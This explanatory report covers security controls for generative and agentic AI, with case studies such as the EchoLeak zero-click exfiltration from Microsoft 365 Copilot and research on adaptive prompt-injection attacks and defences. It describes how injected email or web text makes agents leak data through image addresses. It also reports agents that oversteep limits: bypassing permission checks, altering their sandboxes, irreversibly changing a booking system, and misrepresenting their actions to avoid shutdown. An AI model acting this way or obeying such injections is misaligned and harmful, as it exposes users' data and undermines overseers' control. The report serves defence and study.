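# Security controls for generative and agentic AI: prompt attacks, inference risks, misuse and deceptive behaviour

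## How these systems work, what can go wrong and where controls are placed

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats. Generative AI systems use these models, and related ones for images, audio and video, to make content for people. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs become actions, such as sending an email rather than only drafting it.

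Security controls for generative and agentic AI stop outsiders from steering a model, protect private data, hinder users with harmful aims, and catch unwanted model behaviour. Much of this is ordinary computer security. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from five countries tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks. But language models add problems of their own, and following a single request through the system shows most of them.

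### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email and to answer anyone who wants a meeting.

The assistant's developer has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on the assistant's purpose, tools and behaviour. The application places this prompt before the worker's message. Together they make up the context window, all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

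The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which here fetches unread messages. The model can't access the mailbox directly, so ordinary software around it checks the call against any rules the developer has set, runs the function with the worker's credentials, and adds the result to the context window. That window might now hold eleven emails from eleven different people, several of whom the worker has never met.

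The software then runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model might output a tool call to send a reply. The software runs that too, pastes in a line confirming that the message was sent, and continues the loop until the model writes a final summary for the worker.

Real agents often have more parts: many keep a memory between sessions, and some start sub-agents for pieces of a task. Each part is another place where outside text can get in. In a taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) traces many weaknesses in language-model applications to four common practices, all present in the email assistant: putting instructions in the same text as everything else, taking in third-party material while the system runs, letting other software act on outputs that no person has checked, and feeding the results back into the system in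 a loop.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model computes its next token from a single sequence that contains the system prompt, the worker's request and the eleven emails. Developers mark the parts with role tags, such as system, user and tool, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The tags are also tokens in that sequence, and the model can give them the wrong weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affected this representation more than its tag did.

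This allows prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The injection is indirect when the text is in content the model retrieves, such as one of the eleven emails.

Prompt injection looks familiar to many people who secure websites because it resembles SQL injection. In SQL injection, a site inserts a visitor's typed text into a database command, and a hostile visitor types something that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling the blank with the visitor's text, so the text can only be a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a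 parser tell code from data, which natural language lacks.

NIST calls prompt injection and SQL injection similar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, but a language model processes the recruiter's question and the hidden line in the same way, predicting the next token from both. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is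 a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt attacks cannot be perfectly prevented when a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, and it does not cover systems where something other than the model enforces the separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible ways to enforce it, including blocks of data that the system cannot treat as instructions and external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. It describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard boundary.

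So the practical advice is to assume that some injections will work and to design systems to handle the consequences. David C thinks that if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

### Four kinds of threat

It helps to sort threats by who causes the harm, since that largely decides which control has any chance of working.

Prompt risks come from third parties who write text that a model will later read. The attacker needs no account or access to the system, only a way to get the model to read the text. Microsoft (2025) describes two main outcomes. One is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. EchoLeak, for example, was an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The other is an action the user never wanted, such as sending colleagues a phishing link that passes the usual checks for forged senders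 because it comes from the user's own address.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and inference risks are attacks on the model while it runs. An eavesdropper may learn something from a side channel, which is information a system reveals by how it runs, such as its timing or the size of its data packets. A rival may send huge numbers of queries and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. An attacker may also just run up the operator's bill. The security foundation OWASP groups copying and runaway cost under "unbounded consumption", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

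Misuse occurs when a user seeks a system's help with something harmful that its developer has tried to prevent. The user usually relies on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than one that works only once.

Writers often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the terms overlap in the literature. NIST applies "jailbreak" to some hidden-text attacks, and OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes a legitimate user's own input. The distinction matters for defence because a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked, so the provider can close the culprit's account. After an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and closing the account would punish the wrong person.

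The fourth category is deception, in which the model's own conduct causes the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "strategic deception" for systems that provide false information or hide their capabilities and intentions. Their examples are an agent that misrepresents its actions so that it won't be shut down, and one that conceals a security flaw it found.

AI models are wrong much more often than they are deceptive, and the two can look identical from outside. Suppose the email assistant reports that it answered everyone, when one reply failed to go out. This is an error if the mail tool wrongly returned a success message and the model passed it on, or if the model overlooked a failure notice among thousands of other tokens. It starts to look like deception if the failure appears in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers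 or acts) and the model deliberately omits it from the summary. Researchers call deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task a covert action. It is hard to establish that the model acted deliberately, and the final output alone is rarely enough to show this.

Specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, is a kind of bad conduct distinct from both error and deception. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real incident in August of that year, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The assistant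 did this with access it already had, without needing an attacker or deception. The directorate classified the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour.

### Where the controls sit

The main controls attach to different points on the path of the email request.

| Control | Where it acts | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Before any request, on how the model responds to text | Prevents |
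| Input and output classifiers | On text entering or leaving the model | Detect, and prevent if they block |
| Permissions | On which data and tools the agent can reach | Limit damage |
| Isolation | Around the machine or network where tools run | Limits damage |
| Action approval | Between a tool call and its execution | Limits damage |
| Logging | At every step | Detects |
| Account enforcement | On the user's access, after suspicious activity | Limits damage, prevents repeats |
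| Incident response | After someone notices harm | Limits damage |

Microsoft also distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model outputs. This distinction matters at least as much as the one in the last column.

Training and classifiers are both probabilistic controls. Classifiers are separate models that label inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. A classifier could scan the eleven emails before the assistant reads them, but NIST warns that attackers can target classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Simple lists of forbidden phrases are less effective, because an attacker can always find another wording.

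Permissions can be deterministic. If the assistant has no function for deleting mail, an injected instruction cannot make it delete mail. Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task needs, is long-standing advice that has become urgent with agents. David C cites a version from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which holds that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

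An assistant under that rule could not do much with a stranger's email. A looser approach looks for dangerous combinations. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a source, through which an attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Willison's similar "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Breaking up the combination helps but does not guarantee safety. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, said that researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the three. Fogel also described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it contained everything the hijacked agent needed.

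Isolation confines tools to a restricted environment so that a hijacked agent cannot reach neighbouring systems. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to their own logs, because an agent that can edit its logs can delete evidence of what it did. In Fogel's examples, some agents' outputs had changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain them, so those boundaries have to be set somewhere the agent cannot write.

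Action approval requires a person to approve a tool call before it takes effect. For example, Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This is a strong barrier, but it irritates users if they have to approve actions many times a day.

Logging does not prevent attacks by itself, but attackers usually need several tries, and David C notes that a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. Logs can also miss attacks. In one scenario from the agencies, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry in the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action.

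Account enforcement covers bans, identity checks and limits on the number of queries. It suits misuse and model copying, where the offender has an account, but does not stop an outsider who attacks the agent by sending it an email. Incident response covers revoking credentials, rolling systems back to an earlier state and telling the people affected. How well it works depends on which irreversible actions the agent was allowed to take.

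### Attack success and false refusals

Almost every evaluation of these controls measures attack success rate and false refusals. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a specified test that achieve the attacker's goal. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

Suppose a company tests its email assistant on 200 requests that involve a hostile email and 1,000 ordinary ones. Without a filter, 60 of the 200 attacks succeed, a rate of 30%. With a filter, 6 succeed, or 3%, but the filter also blocks 20 of the 1,000 ordinary requests, a false refusal rate of 2%. If the assistant then handles 10,000 requests a day, of which only 5 involve a hostile email, the filter prevents one or two successful attacks a day and blocks about 200 legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a successful attack could reach, which is determined by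 the assistant's permissions and has little to do with the filter.

An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in coding tasks with injected text. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails. If every attempt had carried the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some targets resisted repeated attacks while others failed quickly.

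How well a defence works also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. Adaptive attacks are designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues report that another team used them to break most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success near zero, but in tests against a fixed list of known attacks.

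Even an accurately measured attack success rate of zero can mislead. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates three things a model can do with an instruction inside a document: execute it, process it as part of the content, or ignore it. Most benchmarks count only the first, so a defence that ignores the instruction scores as well as one that processes it as content. For example, if a colleague's email asks everyone to reply by Friday, an assistant that drops every sentence resembling a command will never follow an instruction injected into that email, but its summary will also omit the deadline.

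## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial product similar to the email assistant described above. Employees ask it about their work, and it answers from their mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could make Copilot send out a company's private data by emailing an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. On June 11, 2025, Microsoft published an advisory under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, and Aim released its findings.

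The researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack still worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the stranger's email.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before its model runs, a search system selects material the employee can access that seems related to the question and adds it to the context window. The search can also return emails from outside the company, so an attacker who has no account and cannot ask Copilot anything directly can still get text into the context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a test email that the team wrote so that questions on a range of workplace subjects would retrieve it.

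Suppose the employee asks for information about a project. The context window then holds the question, some confidential project files and the stranger's email. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in the window, writes it into a web address on the attacker's server, and gives that address in its answer as the location of an image.

As soon as the answer appears, the employee's browser automatically requests the image, and the request includes the full address with the data inside it. The image doesn't have to exist, because the attacker can read the data in the server's log. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study, that the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited.

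Anything in the context window could leak this way, including earlier turns of the chat and any documents the search had found. Other emails in the mailbox could leak only once Copilot retrieved them to answer a question.

The attack got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load content from.

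Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data that the user never agreed to share with that source. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but Ravia prefers the narrower name because it helps people build specific defences. The sign of a scope violation is an outside email that refers to information beyond itself, which is more specific than the signs of prompt injection in general. The claim that existing guardrails cannot handle these violations warrants some caution, because Ravia's article also recommends a product that Aim sells to look for them.

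### Severity, fix and known use

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, both assessments describe an easy attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action and has a high impact on confidentiality. Only Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of data integrity.

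Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no patch to install. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after disclosure. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the evidence comes from Microsoft and a victim would have had little to notice or report. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in the sense that it worked against a live product.

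EchoLeak followed a similar attack on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, which EchoLeak did not require.

### Where the chain could break

Reddy and Gujral match possible defences to the steps of the attack. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so their conclusions about what would help are reasoned predictions.

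The earliest place to intervene is retrieval. If Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, the attacker's instructions would not reach the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources into tiers of trust, answering from internal ones by default, and including outside mail only when the user asks for it. This is inconvenient for people whose job is dealing with outsiders. A sales manager who asks what is holding up a contract wants the customer's last email in the answer, but would have to know to request outside mail. Requesting it also removes the protection. That may be why Reddy and Gujral predict in their summary table that this control would not prevent the final leak, although their text describes EchoLeak as failing "by design" when outside mail is excluded.

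A less restrictive option is to let the email in and mark its source. The application can wrap text from outside senders in tags and instruct the model never to act on commands inside them. Users lose little, because the model can still quote and summarise the email. But the marking works only as far as the model follows that instruction, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag.

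Marks are more dependable when software outside the model also reads them. That software can turn off images in the answer whenever the context window contains an outsider's text, regardless of how the model interprets the text. It can also tell the user that the answer drew on an outside email. In EchoLeak, Copilot's model could omit that fact because it influenced which sources appeared. The drawback is that answers become plainer whenever outside email is involved, which in many jobs is most of the time.

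The assistant's output can also be restricted. Amazon's workplace assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar weakness, and according to *Trust No AI*, Amazon responded by no longer rendering links. Without links, users have to find and open the sources themselves. A less strict rule allows links and images only from approved domains, which keeps internal documents clickable but blocks a link to a supplier's web page or a chart from a news site.

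Limits on outbound connections apply even if a bad link gets through. Copilot's content security policy was one such limit, but the version Ravia published allows more than two dozen domains, several of them with all their subdomains. Shortening such a list risks breaking icons, previews and other content the product loads from those domains. A browser policy also restricts only requests made by the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email led the tool itself to visit the attacker's web address with the stolen data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might not have registered it.

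Data labels can limit what an attacker is able to steal. Reddy and Gujral mention a rule against summarising content labelled "confidential". This would have kept labelled files out of the leak, provided that the software withheld them from the model entirely. But it would also have made Copilot useless for the documents that many employees most want help with, and it would not protect sensitive files that nobody had labelled.

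In Reddy and Gujral's table, most of the controls expected to stop the automatic leak restrict where data can be sent: lists of permitted addresses, a strict browser policy, and a proxy that loads only images the application has approved. The exception is human review of external content. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen products with similar flaws and observes that vendors also usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

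### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Blocking the outbound channel works because this kind of data theft needs all three parts of Willison's trifecta: private data to steal, untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data outside. Willison prefers removing one of the three to relying on filters, because catching 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security.

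EchoLeak had all three. The private data was the company's files and messages, and the untrusted content was the email. The external channel is less obvious, because Copilot could not send an email on its own and had no tool for contacting outside servers. But it could write text, and the browser turned some of that text into network requests. This counts as external communication under Willison's definition, which includes loading an image or offering a link.

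Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's because changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment, which can do damage without leaking any data.

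Meta illustrates the rule with an email bot. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which removes C. The third option is the natural choice for Copilot, since employees want it to read both outside mail and company files.

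Microsoft had more or less made that choice already. Copilot needed a person to send its emails, a filter removed external links, and the browser policy restricted connections, so Copilot nominally had A and B without C. EchoLeak worked because Copilot still had C in practice. The rule would not have helped a designer who checked only the list of tools. Meta describes the reduction in risk as deterministic, but that holds only if the system actually lacks the excluded property.

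The rule also allows some unsafe pairs. An agent with A and C but no private data can still post an attacker's message or damage a shared document. Meta does not present the rule as complete protection and recommends combining it with least privilege and other layers of defence.

### Assistants that need all three

One objection is that this rules out much of what people want agents for. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to read strangers' emails, consult a private calendar and send replies. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that the agents companies already deploy often have all three properties. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how much the condition restricts the use of agents.

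The objection is a weak defence of Copilot's design in 2025, because answering a question about a project does not require loading an image from an unknown server. Much of the apparent need for all three comes from treating external communication as something an agent either has or lacks, when it can be restricted. Meta's travel assistant, for example, searches the web and holds private details, but it may visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has composed. It can still look up hotels but cannot write a passport number into an address and visit it. The same restriction on images would have stopped EchoLeak, because the leaking address had to be newly written to contain the data.

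The meeting assistant could work in a similar way. If ordinary software writes each reply by adding a time and a yes or no to a fixed template, a hijacked model can reveal when the user is free but cannot attach a contract. The drawback is that the replies would not sound personal.

Some tasks can also be split into two stages. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet without access to private systems, then gain that access after software has permanently switched off its outside communication. Any injected text is still in the context window, but the model has no way to send out what it reads afterwards. This works for research that ends in an internal report, but not for a negotiation, where the agent has to keep exchanging messages with the other party.

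The objection still holds for an agent that really needs free-form replies, private data and strangers' mail. Meta proposes human approval for such agents, but concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for a background process. An assistant that handles hundreds of messages overnight must either wait until morning for approval or run with a risk that the rule was meant to exclude.

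### The same chain in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another attack on Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that carried instructions for Copilot's enterprise search. After one click from the victim, Copilot searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address. The demonstration extracted an email's subject line, which can contain a login code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

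This attack started differently from EchoLeak but sent data out in almost the same way, using an image that loaded automatically through a Microsoft domain the browser policy allowed. That domain was on the list Ravia had published a year earlier. Varonis now advises security teams to look for any permitted domain that will fetch a user-supplied address, because such a domain can pass data to places the policy forbids.

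The closer repeat came on December 3, 2026, when *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attacks on Copilot from the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks. Each begins with an email that the victim never opens but that Copilot retrieves while handling a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code that Copilot ran in the third. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the environment where that code ran, but the block failed.

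Microsoft patched the three routes between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, but the dates support this claim. More than a year after the EchoLeak fix, a stranger's email could still enter the same context window as private company data, and Copilot's model still followed the instructions in the email.

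## Browser agents: training and filtering against hidden instructions

A browser agent is a language model that works in the user's own web browser, reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites, often while the user is logged in to email, shopping and bank accounts. It routinely reads text written by strangers, whereas EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving a single stranger's email. Anthropic offers a browser agent as an extension called Claude for Chrome, OpenAI built one into its Atlas browser, and Google has added one to Chrome.

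Browsing is hard to secure, according to Anthropic, because every page, embedded document, advertisement and script can carry an injected instruction, and because an agent that obeys one can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. The agent has to read guest reviews, which anyone can write, and it has to be able to pay. One review might contain an instruction, invisible to a person, to book a different hotel or to type the user's home address into a form.

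### Defences between the page and the click

The earliest defence is training. A developer builds simulated websites and inboxes, plants injections in them, and has the model attempt ordinary tasks there. Training rewards runs in which the model finishes the user's task and penalises those in which it carries out the planted one. The reward needs both parts because a model that abandons a booking whenever a review looks odd resists the attack but fails the user. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the combined goal task integrity and does not accept a defence that drops the user's task as a solution.

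Developers also rely on the instruction hierarchy, the trained ranking of roles described earlier, which puts web pages below the developer and the user. The ranking works much better when the attack is in the user's own message. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones, so the indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often.

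A likely reason is that when a user's message contradicts the system prompt, the model can settle the conflict by rank alone and follow the system prompt. It cannot ignore the hotel's page, because the user sent it there for the price, the address and the cancellation rules. It has to distinguish information from instructions line by line.

Classifiers can filter out some hidden instructions so that the model doesn't have to resist all of them itself. Some are small enough to run on every page, while others are full language models that rewrite the text to remove the suspected injection. Their weakness is that they judge text by how it looks, which the attacker controls.

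Site restrictions use ordinary software to keep an agent away from banks, or confine it to a list of approved sites, without judging any text. An agent confined to one hotel-booking site cannot send the user's address to an attacker's server, even if it follows instructions hidden in a review. It can still book the wrong hotel, because the hostile review is on the approved site. A short list also defeats the purpose of a general browsing agent, which many people use because they don't know in advance which sites they need.

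The final control is action approval, usually a confirmation box that appears before the browser agent pays, sends a message or shares private data. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. According to Blockchain News, the user sees exactly what the agent would send and has to confirm it, or the software blocks the transfer. This covers page visits in Atlas and searches by the Deep Research tool. Showing the data gives the user a basis for the decision, unlike a box that only asks whether the agent may continue.

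Meta concedes that users may still click yes without reading. They have little reason to read, because if an agent asks for approval twenty times a day and falls for one injection a year, users see about 7,300 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Better training makes malicious requests even rarer, which gives users still less reason to read.

The pause also has to be enforced by software the model cannot switch off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards, describes cases from internal use in which the model worked around broken permission hooks or started sub-agents with permission checks disabled. It did so to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If an agent can bypass a permission check to help a user, the check would offer little protection when an attacker is directing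 the agent.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Training, the hierarchy and classifiers are all probabilistic, so their value depends on how often attacks still succeed against them. For years researchers mostly measured this attack success rate with static tests, which run the same hand-written injections against every defence, but a real attacker can see that an injection failed and write another.

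*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in computer vision, where many defences for image classifiers had high reported robustness against fixed attacks but failed in 2018 when researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020 another team broke thirteen defences whose developers had already used adaptive tests. An adaptive test therefore also proves little if the people running it don't try hard enough to break the defence.

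For language models the best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. This is the work, mentioned earlier, that broke most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection more than 90% of the time. It used four kinds of adaptive attack:

- gradient methods, which use a model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text bring the attack closer to success
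- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes
- search, which generates many variants and develops the best ones
- people, who try things by hand and learn from the failures

Ma and colleagues call the study a valuable worst-case test, because its strongest attackers had the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Someone planting text in a hotel review usually has none of these. People also helped generate many of the attacks, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

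AutoDojo, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built in response, gives the attacker much less access and information. The attacker can write to one place the agent will read, such as a review or a transaction record. It does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask, and it learns only how often an injection succeeds. Someone trying to redirect payments would be in roughly that position, because they would see only the payments that arrived.

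The attack starts with a list of known injections, each scored by the number of different user requests in which it hijacks the agent. In each round, a language model uses the scores to guess what kind of defence is active and writes one new injection. The benchmark tests it on the defended agent and adds the result to the list. After a small, fixed number of rounds, the attack returns the best injection the model has written.

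Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older OpenAI model, as the agent, five of the defences kept the success rate of static attacks near zero, but AutoDojo got past four of those five. The exception was Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls from outside the model. Against PIGuard, a classifier built to catch injections, the success rate rose from 0% with static attacks to 28.0% with AutoDojo. A current model would probably resist more of these injections by itself, so 28.0% is a poor estimate of the risk to today's browser agents. The increase does suggest that PIGuard had learned to recognise the benchmark's own phrasing.

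He and colleagues found a similar gap in seven defences, including PIGuard. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. That gap of 20.1 percentage points shrank to 11.5 on a small Llama model. The comparison probably overstates the effect of adaptation, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, to save computation, and He and colleagues describe those 40 as a "vulnerable subset".

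Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *CODEL*. They rewrote by hand 48 attacks from AgentDojo, the static benchmark on which AutoDojo is based, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the targeted tool the same. Each rewritten attack made the sensitive action part of a plausible sequence of work instead of demanding it at once, so the agent took several reasonable steps before doing anything wrong.

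| Defence | Successes with original wording | Successes after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| TSGuard (guardrail) | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

TSGuard performed barely better than no defence. These rewrites made only a modest change of style and were not optimised against a particular defence, yet they removed much of the measured protection.

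The pattern also holds for newer models and for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most successful attacks were ones that adjusted after each reply.

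Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request was open-ended. They sorted tasks into three types: the user names the action and all its details, names the action but leaves the details to a document ("pay this bill"), or leaves even the action open ("do what the email asks"). People delegate to agents to avoid spelling everything out, so a benchmark full of precise requests will make an agent look safer than it is in use.

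### Training against a moving attacker

A model trained on fixed injections may learn only their style. Yang et al. and He et al. both address this by continually changing the injections during training, but they differ on what the model should learn.

RETA, a method from He and colleagues, trains the model to reason after every tool result about whether its next action follows from what the user asked. It relies on the fact that an attacker can rewrite the web page but not the user's request. Most other defences check whether a passage resembles an injection. If the user wanted a hotel and a review suggests typing a home address into an unrelated form, that action does not follow from the request, however the suggestion is worded.

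RETA first trains an attacking model against a frozen copy of the agent. Without an incentive to vary its attacks, such a model finds one trick that works and repeats it. RETA therefore keeps a running dictionary of the strategies already seen and gives the attacker extra reward for successful attacks that the dictionary does not cover. It then trains the defending model on the collected attacks, with rewards for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning about how the two relate.

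Six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting agents, which kept most of their usefulness. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. The defence is likely to be weakest on open-ended requests. When a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, checking actions against the user's task rules out very little.

CoDeL, a method from Yang and colleagues, focuses on delayed attacks and alternates between attack and defence for several rounds. In each round, a search program looks for injections that beat the current model, varying their placement, approach and wording. It favours attacks that the agent is slow to act on, because these leave the fewest signs when the agent reads the text. After the model trains on these attacks, many stop working, and the search moves on to others.

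The method's scoring balances safety against usefulness. The model loses 8 points for a step in which the attack succeeds and gains 2 for one in which it identifies and refuses the attack. Separately, it gains 1.2 points for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted step. Refusing an injection and advancing the task in the same step therefore earns 3.2 points, while refusing it and wasting the step loses half a point.

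CoDeL cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2% across three benchmarks and two base models. With CoDeL, the agent completed 83.1% of user tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% for the strongest competing defence.

These large improvements weaken the idea that training can only teach a model to spot familiar phrases. But each team chose the attacks used to test its own method. The 2020 result on image defences is a reason for caution, because those developers had also tested against adaptive attacks and outsiders still broke their defences. RETA's attackers also worked without the model's weights, so its results don't cover the strongest attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

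### Measured rates in commercial agents

Anthropic has published the more detailed figures. It tested Claude for Chrome with an internal "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many injection techniques known to work, and compared the models alone, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the resulting attack success rate of 1%, from late 2025, as "meaningful risk" and not a solved problem. By then, Anthropic had improved both its classifiers and the interventions that follow a detection.

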